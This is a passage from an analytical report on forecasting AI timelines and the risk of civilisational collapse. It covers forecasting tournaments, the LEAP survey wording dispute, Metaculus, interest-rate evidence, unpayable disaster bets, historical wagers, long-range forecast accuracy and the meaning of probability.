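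Consistent forecasters can expect new evidence to change their probabilities, but they can't expect it, on average, to move them towards an opponent's view. The gap closes when one side gets answers it thought unlikely, and the two groups hardly disagreed about the years before 2030. They also differed on which evidence would most change their forecasts. The concerned group cared most about research on controlling AI, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI seeking power or helping to develop lethal technologies.

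Much of the disagreement was, in effect, about which reference class to use. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Reading about AI for eighty hours does not settle which class is right. Forecasters of collapse face the same difficulty when one counts from the first states and another from the first nuclear weapons.

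### Rewarding a forecast that may never resolve

A Brier score needs an outcome. Karger and colleagues wanted forecasters to have a reason to think hard about questions that would not resolve in time, and one solution is to score each person against other people's forecasts. This is called reciprocal scoring. If *x* is what a forecaster writes down and *M* is the median answer of a separate group working on the same question, then the penalty is

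$$(x - M)^2$$

The forecaster cannot see the other group's answers. If that group's members are skilled and are trying to forecast well, the best guess about their median will often be the forecaster's own best estimate of the truth. Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), using questions with known answers. Participants scored on how well they predicted the other group's median were about as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes.

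The method can reward forecasters for agreeing on a wrong number. If both groups expect each other to say 5%, everyone can answer 5% and receive a perfect score, whether the true risk is 0.1% or 50%. Forecasters can converge on any well-known number in this way. The tournament's background material mentioned Ord's 10% estimate for AI, and one participant suspected that others had treated it as the most pessimistic respectable answer. The test on questions with known answers is only partly reassuring, because participants there had facts to converge on.

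In the 2022 tournament, people who predicted others' views well also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Some evidence links this skill to accuracy on short-range questions, which is a reason to prefer the lower estimates. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with an extreme view will predict the median less accurately than someone with an ordinary view, even if the extreme view is correct.

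Another solution is to let a future panel decide what happened. This helps with questions like "Was AI progress rapid?", where people may disagree even after the event, but it also led to a public dispute.

### A dispute about 23%

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to question the same people repeatedly about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results from 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts were far more cautious than company leaders' warnings.

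One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and finds cures for cancer by itself. Panellists were asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description. The report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely matching this scenario, although panellists had not been asked for a probability.

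The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the two differ. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognise it, and if it does not, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The average share to expect is

$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%$$

so an expert who believes 23% should answer 36%. Even that depends on the scoring rule. The panel used squared error, which rewards the average. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median, which in this example is 20%, because the panel will probably be in the world without rapid progress. An answer of 23% could therefore come from someone who thinks rapid progress quite unlikely, or from someone who distrusts the panel.

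The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defended the question itself. He argued that direct questions about vague scenarios cannot be scored, and that a panellist who will always say "rapid" can still give useful information about how the others will vote. He also objected that critics were making too much of one question in a long report. The titotal post accepts that the other findings stand, and recommends asking for the plain probability first, then adding questions that can be scored. That would have avoided the problem but made the survey slightly longer.

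It is still unclear what the 23% measures. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Other respondents probably gave a plain probability too, in which case the original wording happened to describe their answers correctly.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also complained that even the slow scenario assumed too much, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. Those robots may well arrive later than the scenario assumed, but its forecast that AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours now looks modest compared with METR's recent measurements.

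### What the panel expects now

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as a person. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

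The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates assume that the panel agrees before 2100, so they leave out the 20% chance that it does not. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 0.8 gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts their unconditional median in the late 2050s. This calculation treats the median answers as if one person had given them. The 20% includes futures where AGI is impossible, where it takes more than a century, where the panel cannot agree, and where a collapse ends either AI research or the panel.

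The forecasts are late for a fairly undemanding target, which doesn't require robots and allows the machine to be expensive. HLMI requires both physical ability and low cost, yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 put it at 2047. Perhaps the panellists are more cautious, or they expect the panel to be slow to agree.

In the same wave, the institute also asked how important AI would be by 2040, using Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts put 35% on Levels 9 and 10 together, and superforecasters about 32%. This is close to a forecast of transformative AI, and well above the 20% for AGI by 2039. Either the experts think AI can transform society before it can do almost every office job, or they answered the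 two questions from different general impressions.

Since the summer of 2025, the average superforecaster had raised their expectations by 0.39 of a level and the average expert by 0.20. Both groups also forecast that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's benchmark would reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. By the time the survey closed in May, a model had already passed three hours.

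The institute also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its published summary does not list the answers, so readers cannot tell from it how many panellists named war or depression as an obstacle. The next wave included a question about disasters, with the same threshold as the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for slow and rapid AI progress to 2030.

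| Catastrophe by 2100 | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the total risk | about 30% | 67% |
| From other causes (calculated) | about 5% | about 5% |

The last row is calculated from the others. With rapid progress, the experts gave 15% for a catastrophe from any cause, which leaves 5% after subtracting the risk from AI. With slow progress, the 2% risk from AI is about 30% of a total of 6.7%, which leaves 4.7%. In both cases, the hazard from other causes is about 0.07% a year, near the bottom of the range from 2022. This rough calculation suggests that the experts do not expect faster AI progress to change the other dangers much, and that they have not become more worried about those dangers in four years.

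Government action looks much more likely than catastrophe. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Restricting one release would fall far short of stopping research, but it would be a small step towards what Chalmers called a motivational defeater.

A combined forecast of collapse and AI most needs conditional forecasts like those in the table, but people rarely give them. AI systems may eventually supply them cheaply. Alexander (2026) describes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* how these systems already match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he lists answering conditional questions among the skills that researchers still have to test.

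### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anybody can submit forecasts, which it combines into a community estimate. Users mainly earn points rather than money, so it is more like a permanent tournament than a market. People often cite its forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

Its main AGI question, open since 2020, requires one system to pass four tests. The system must withstand two hours of conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, and must assemble a complicated model car from instructions. It must also score highly on a broad set of academic exams and on a set of programming problems. The last two tests are now the easy ones, so the date the question resolves depends largely on when a system can assemble the car and when someone runs the two-hour conversation test.

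In 2020, the community typically forecast a date about fifty years away. By December 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, it gave a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2031. More recently, Sarma and colleagues placed the central estimates of forecasting platforms in the 2030s. The large shift between 2020 and 2024 shows that users respond to news, though an accurate forecast in 2020 would not have needed so much revision. Expectations about robots may explain why the date is not even earlier. In late 2025, the median forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032.

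Metaculus has a set of disaster questions named after Ragnarök, the end of the world in Norse myth. The main question is whether the human population will fall by at least 10% within any five-year period before 2100. Others cover what would cause the fall and whether it would reach 95%. The threshold is again based on deaths, so it has the same weakness as the tournament's.

Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024) asks for the chance of reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. In October 2025 the forecast was 5%, from 99 forecasters. If the combined hazard is constant, that means about a 12% chance each year that one of the two occurs, given that neither has yet. The forecast does not show how much of this hazard comes from each event. If they are independent, a 7% chance of no AGI and a 71% chance of no conflict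 would give 5%, but so would a 20% chance of no AGI and a 25% chance of no conflict. A major conflict also need not be a collapse, so only a small part of the hazard can come from a collapse that halts AI development.

### What interest rates say about growth and extinction

Financial markets contain far more money than any tournament, and people who buy thirty-year bonds have a strong reason to care about the next thirty years. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) to test whether investors expect transformative AI. (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.)

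People save in order to spend later. If they expect to be vastly richer in ten years, they have little reason to save today, and if they expect to be dead, they have even less. In either case borrowers must offer higher interest to attract savings. A standard equation gives the real interest rate *r*, which is the rate after inflation:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g + \delta$$

Here ρ is impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, *g* at 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 20%, the rate becomes 21%. If expected growth stays at 2% but extinction risk is 5% a year, the rate is 8%. Low long-term rates are therefore evidence against both very fast growth and a high risk of extinction.

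In practice investors would be unsure. Suppose there is a chance *p* that, by the time a bond is repaid after *T* years, people are either extinct or so rich that the money hardly matters to them. The buyer values the bond at only 1 − *p* of its usual price, and its yearly return rises by

$$\Delta r = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

| Chance of explosive growth or extinction before repayment | Rise in a 10-year rate | Rise in a 30-year rate |
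|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish checked the theory against data from several countries, using inflation-linked bonds and growth forecasts. Real interest rates tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth. The evidence on the risk of death is more limited and comes from studies in which people who feared an early death or a nuclear war saved less. Thirty-year inflation-linked US government bonds paid about 1.5% when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their results. They concluded that investors did not assign a high probability to transformative AI, good or bad, arriving within thirty years.

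By 2025 the same bonds paid about 2.5%. If AI had caused the whole rise, then by the table investors had raised their probability by about 25 percentage points from near zero. But governments were also borrowing heavily, and central banks had raised rates to fight inflation. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at shorter periods in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). Around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if each release had convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer.

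One objection is that bond investors may not have thought about transformative AI. Chow and his co-authors reply that anyone who knows better can profit by borrowing at long-term rates or by betting that bond prices will fall. They need not wait for AI to arrive, because they profit as soon as other investors change their minds. This is a fair reply if that happens soon, but an investor who has to wait ten years may lose patience or clients first.

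The equation also describes an average person. If AI made the owners of a few companies rich while others lost their jobs, frightened workers might save more and push rates down. AGI also doesn't have to mean fast growth. Someone could expect AGI within a few years and still buy a thirty-year bond if they thought the economy would take decades to respond. The test is fairly good at ruling out that investors as a whole put something like 50% on explosive growth or extinction within ten years. It couldn't detect a 10% chance, because the effect would be too hard to separate from everything else that moves interest rates.

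A collapse that people survive makes the test weaker still, because it pushes rates the other way. People who expect to be poor have a good reason to save. Suppose that over thirty years there is a 10% chance of explosive growth or extinction, and a 10% chance of a collapse that leaves people with half as much to spend. With γ at 1, a dollar is then worth twice as much to them. Compared with a world that faces neither danger, the expected value of a dollar repaid is

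$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1$$

and the interest rate does not move at all. If the government defaults during the collapse, the last term becomes zero. The rate rises by 0.7 points, exactly as if investors had put 20% on explosive growth or extinction and nothing on a collapse.

### Bets that nobody can collect

A market could ask about collapse directly, with a contract that pays one dollar if it happens. The trouble is that the exchange, the banks and the buyer's account would all have to survive. Let *p* be the chance of collapse, *f* the chance that the contract pays if there is one, and *m* the value of a dollar afterwards compared with a dollar in normal times. Ignoring interest, and supposing that normal payouts are always honoured, a buyer breaks even at a price of

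$$\pi = \frac{p f m}{p f m + (1-p)}$$

Suppose that *p* is 10%. If the contract certainly pays and money keeps its value, the price is 10 cents, as it should be. If there is only a one-in-ten chance of being paid, the price falls to about 1 cent. If there is no chance, it falls to zero, however likely the collapse is. The seller keeps the money in every future where money still exists. A low price on such a market therefore cannot tell a safe world from one where winners go unpaid. (The error can also go the other way. If payment is certain but a dollar is worth twice as much after the collapse, the price is 18 cents.)

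Scoring forecasts with points does not solve this problem. A Metaculus user who gives extinction a 0% chance will never lose points for it, because if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast.

Long deadlines also distort market prices. Suppose a contract on collapse by 2100 costs 5 cents, and a trader is certain that there will be no collapse. They could take the other side for 95 cents and collect a dollar in 74 years, a return of 0.07% a year. Government bonds pay far more, so the trader has no reason to correct the price, and it can stay wrong for decades.

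The person who expects the disaster can instead take the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average if the chance that AI ends the world by then is above 50%. The arrangement works between two people who trust each other, but anyone lending to a stranger has to believe that a person who expects the world to end will keep enough money to repay them.

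Markets can price events small enough that winning bets would still be paid, such as a conflict over Taiwan or a year of falling world output. A forecaster could use these markets to estimate the probability of a war or a depression, but would need another source for the probability that it then grows into a collapse that halts research.

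## How earlier long-range forecasts turned out

People have been forecasting thinking machines and the end of industrial growth for more than fifty years, so some of the predicted dates have passed. Most of these forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many were too vague to judge later, and that others depend on data nobody collects any more. The forecasts with clear outcomes mostly concern events much smaller than a collapse or the arrival of AGI.

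### Dated predictions of machine intelligence

Chalmers lists four well-known predictions. Two have failed, and the other two run until 2030.

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, statistician | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000 | Wrong |
| Vernor Vinge, novelist | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | A runaway growth of machine intelligence by 2021 | Wrong |
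| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 | Open |

Good meant a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and nobody had built anything close to one by 2000. Yudkowsky expected computers to double in speed every two years until machines took over designing them, after which each doubling would take half as long as the one before. He later abandoned both the date and the argument.

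The two open predictions look much more likely to come true now than they did in 2010, when Chalmers wrote that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him. If human-level AI arrives by 2030, Kurzweil will have been right partly by accident, because he based his date on when people would be able to emulate a whole human brain, and the AI systems that have made 2030 plausible don't do that.

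Famous predictions are also a poor sample, because people forget most of the others. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. The analysis also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, but in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed it was a mistake. Even a correct comparison of the dates would not have shown which group was more accurate.

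Over the last decade, forecasters have sharply shortened their expected wait for AI. In the large surveys of AI researchers, it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, and on Metaculus from about fifty years in 2020 to about seven in 2024. The complaint that people always put AI about twenty years away, and that their dates are therefore uninformative, may once have been fair, but it doesn't fit this period. The newer dates could still be badly wrong. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has no resolved forecasts with which to check anyone's calibration.

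### Resolved questions about AI progress

Forecasts on smaller questions about AI can be checked. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual results on four AI tests.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
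| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this at about 2%.

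On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, a strong reason to trust them more about AI. But the same improvement in language models determined all four results, so together they probably provide little more evidence than one or two independent questions would.

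Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. The forecasters were therefore not sceptical of new technology in general, and making all their forecasts more optimistic by the same amount would not have helped.

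Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat the trend rule. One reason is that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always forecasts no change will do well on such questions until the year a collapse happens.

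The organisers had hoped to use participants' near-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. So far this has helped little, because the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and includes whether Nick Bostrom believes that AGI exists. Experts put the probability of a "yes" at 9% and superforecasters put it at 1%, so a "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91.

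The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey in the winter of 2024–25 forecast only one year ahead. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
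| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but they were easier to make than they seem because about two-thirds of the respondents answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%.

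The largest error was in the revenue forecast, which was too low even though the respondents were unusually bullish about AI. The survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would at most triple, which would have taken it from the actual figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $19.2 billion. It grew almost fivefold.

Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, on a naive reading, their accuracy on benchmarks means the world is roughly on track for that date, but respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were about equally accurate. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about how long it will take to get from those scores to a machine that can do every job.

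### Famine and scarcity

Forecasts of collapse have a bad reputation, largely because of some that appeared around 1970. William and Paul Paddock, in *Famine 1975!* (1967), expected mass famine by the mid-1970s and advised the United States to stop sending food to countries they thought beyond saving, including India. The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Terrible famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people that decade, far fewer than Ehrlich had predicted.

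The forecasters were right that the population would keep growing fast, but wrong about food. A 1980 forecast that Open Philanthropy cites put world population at 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. New varieties helped raise India's wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, and farmers were already planting them when Ehrlich's book came out. Pressures such as population growth are often easier to project than people's responses to them. World3, which doesn't include prices, is also weak at projecting these responses.

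Ehrlich then made a forecast that was much easier to score. The economist Julian Simon had offered to bet that any raw material would become cheaper by any future date. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted in 1980 and chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. According to The San Diego Union-Tribune, they took $200 worth of each at that year's prices. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. Meadows writes that the prices were corrected for inflation. All five fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

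Simon was partly lucky. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, examined the prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets by a wide margin. Econlib describes a similar check by the data scientist Hannah Ritchie, who found that the winner changed from decade to decade and that the prices in 2022 were not much different from those in 1900. (Both findings can be true if prices rise a little in most decades and fall sharply in a few.)

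Simon's win in his ten-year bet with Ehrlich over metal prices is weak evidence even about metals. If the bundle had a 60% chance of getting cheaper under Simon's theory and a 40% chance under Ehrlich's, the result should raise an undecided person's confidence in Simon's theory from 50% to 60%. It is even weaker evidence about collapse, because metal prices could be low when a nuclear war starts, or high because a prosperous world is building so much.

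Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed a rematch, with $1,000 bet on each of several trends. Three of those listed in Econlib (2008) were that 2002–2004 would be warmer than 1992–1994, and that the air would contain more carbon dioxide and more nitrous oxide in 2004 than in 1994. All three came true, but Simon had declined the bet, partly because he preferred direct measures of human welfare. *Truth Serum* argues that Ehrlich and Schneider had chosen bets that everyone should expect Simon to lose even if he was right about the world. If so, losing them would have been almost no evidence against his views.

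### A bet on a biological disaster

In 2017 Martin Rees bet the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By "bioerror" Rees meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. The loser would give $400 to charity, according to the terms quoted by Matt Ridley, a science writer who knows both men.

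Covid-19 killed at least 1.8 million people in 2020, enough for Rees's forecast, but whether he was right depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) treated him as the clear winner, while Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, was still asking whether it was time to decide.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a rule for settling their bet. Rees would win if at least two of eleven named public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. With weeks to go, none had. Ridley thinks Rees was right but expected him to lose because the agencies had little reason to take a position. Pinker also expected to win, although he put his credence in a leak at 0.6. Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men* that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, whereas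 a credence should take in all the relevant information.

The result of the bet and the lesson from it can therefore point in opposite directions. Suppose someone in 2017 was undecided between a pessimistic view that gave such a disaster a 50% chance by 2020 and an optimistic view that gave it 5%. If the disaster definitely happened, their credence in the pessimistic view should rise to 91%, and if it definitely did not, it should fall to 34%. Someone who is 60% sure that it happened should end up between the two:

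$$0.6 \times 91\% + 0.4 \times 34\% \approx 68\%$$

They should move towards Rees's view even if Pinker wins the bet. Neither result would be much evidence about a collapse severe enough to halt AI research, since that research continued through a pandemic that killed millions.

### How little survival proves

Rees's larger forecast was that civilisation has no better than an even chance of surviving this century, and most of the century is still to come. If the risk is the same every year, even odds of surviving the century imply about an 85% chance of no collapse between 2003 and now, so the lack of a collapse so far is only weak evidence against the forecast.

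A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a quiet period favours one estimate over another. If one person thinks the risk of collapse is *q*₁ per century and another thinks it is *q*₂, then after *t* centuries without a collapse the ratio in favour of the first is

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_2}\right)^t$$

If *q*₁ is 0.1% and *q*₂ is 10%, the ratio after the 80 years since the first nuclear weapons is (0.999/0.9) to the power 0.8, or about 1.09. Someone who started undecided between the two estimates should now put 52% on the lower one. It would take about 2,200 quiet years to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

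| Estimated risk of collapse | Chance of 80 quiet years | Ratio in favour of 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 10% per century | 92% | 1.09 |
| 50% per century | 57% | 1.7 |
| 1% per year | 45% | 2.2 |
| 5% per year | 1.7% | 60 |

Civilisation's survival so far is good evidence against a collapse risk of 5% a year, but almost no evidence against a risk of 10% a century. Anyone who thinks 10% a century is too high has to argue from other evidence, such as how wars start or how quickly societies recover.

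### Forecasts over 25 years

A fairer test of long-range forecasting needs many questions with differing outcomes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated how likely countries' borders were to change. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a chance they would not have if asked to name the American president 25 years ahead.

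The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" rows assign every country a probability equal to the event's actual frequency, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear powers: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear powers: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
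| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Scores get worse with time, partly because more countries change in 25 years than in five. Dividing by the base-rate score removes most of this effect. If *B* is the forecasters' score and *B*₀ the base-rate score, their skill is

$$1-\frac{B}{B_0}$$

Forecasting skill on borders fell from about 36% at ten years to 12% at 25, and specialists did no better than anyone else. Specialists' skill on nuclear weapons fell less, from about 67% to 50%. These skill percentages are approximate because the published scores are rounded. For the 25-year period, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not.

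This is real but limited evidence of long-range skill. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea crossed the nuclear threshold. A sceptic could say the specialists were lucky or the questions were easy. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they chose favourable questions in a calm period. However, the specialists kept their lead when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also built a bomb.

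They also extended the trend in the scores beyond 25 years. After a little over fifty years, forecasters would do no better on borders than someone who always answers 50%, while the nuclear specialists would still do better after a hundred. Always answering 50% is a very weak benchmark when events are rare. It scores 0.25, whereas forecasting no change scored better over the 25 years, at 0.12 on nuclear weapons and 0.23 on borders.

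The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Specialists in nuclear proliferation | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have scored better so far because they gave lower probabilities and no such attack happened. If one had happened before 2007, they would have scored worse, with a ten-year Brier score of about 0.9 for a typical specialist and about 0.8 for the others. Their better record also doesn't help forecast the rest of the century, because the two groups gave nearly the same answers for it.

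A 5% annual risk of nuclear war would have left a 28% chance of no nuclear war in the 25 years from 1997 to 2022. That outcome would have been almost certain if the risk were a billion times smaller, so the absence of war favours the smaller risk by 3.6 to 1. Tetlock and colleagues are therefore slightly too pessimistic when they remark that we will never know which risk was the true one.

One recommendation for rare disasters is to use a logarithmic score, in which the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If a disaster occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a reason to distinguish a small risk from a minute one, although they still have to wait for a disaster to see the difference in their scores.

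### AI systems as forecasters

According to Scott Alexander, AI systems already match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, most of which resolve within a year or so. Recent news is a good guide over such a short period, and developers can improve their systems by testing them on thousands of similar questions with known answers. Forecasts of a collapse by 2100 have neither advantage. The best human forecasters have no proven skill at predicting events fifty years ahead, so matching them on short-range questions does not show that an AI system has that skill.

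Researchers could test AI systems over longer periods without waiting, for example by training one only on text written before 1990 and scoring its forecasts for 2015. Keeping every later fact out of the training data is difficult, but they could then ask thousands of questions about wars, prices and inventions instead of the few dozen that Tetlock had. The test would still include no global collapse, because none happened in those 25 years.

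## What a probability of a distant event means

A forecast of a "10% chance of collapse by 2100" does not describe anything that people will see, because by the end of 2100 civilisation will either have collapsed or not. A government that wants to use the number needs to know what it measures, which could be how often something happens, how strongly the world tends to produce it, or how confident somebody is that it will happen.

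### Frequencies, chances and degrees of belief

On the simplest frequency view, the probability of an event is the share of actual cases in which it happens. This works well for a coin that people toss thousands of times. But if a coin is tossed only once, the probability of heads is 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair, and if it is never tossed, heads has no probability. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. There is only one stretch of history between now and 2100, so on this view the probability of a collapse by then is either 0 or 1.

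Some frequentists use an imaginary endless series of cases instead. "10% by 2100" would then mean that if history ran again and again from today, a tenth of the runs would include a collapse by that date. Blanco and colleagues could run each of their imagined futures 200 times, but we can observe only one run of the real world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) raises the question of whether there is any fact about what such a series would contain. Richard von Mises, who defended a version of this view, accepted that a single person's "probability of death" has no meaning, and he would presumably have said the same about a single civilisation's probability of collapse.

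On a second view, probability is a physical feature of the world, usually called chance or propensity. A radium atom has a 50% chance of decaying within 1,600 years, whatever anyone believes about it. The world's present weapons, climate and politics might likewise give civilisation a definite chance of collapsing by 2100. Physicists can measure the atom's chance by watching billions of identical atoms, but there is only one Earth, so no experiment could show whether the chance of collapse is 1% or 10%.

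Chance is an even worse fit for some of the uncertainty about AI. Whether today's training methods can produce high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) may already be settled, just as it is settled whether a given large number is prime. If so, a researcher could still reasonably be 50% confident that the methods can, but that figure would describe the researcher's uncertainty rather than a physical chance.

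Most of the forecasters in this report use "probability" to mean a degree of belief, or credence. A person can have a credence about an event that happens only once or never. The drawback is that the number describes the forecaster's own confidence, so if one forecaster says 1% and another says 10%, both may be reporting correctly.

People who argue about such numbers usually think that one of them fits the evidence better. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends a notion that would make sense of this, *evidential probability*, which is the degree to which the evidence supports a claim, whatever anyone thinks. But he declines to say how to measure it, and some philosophers doubt that it exists.

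### Bets and coherence

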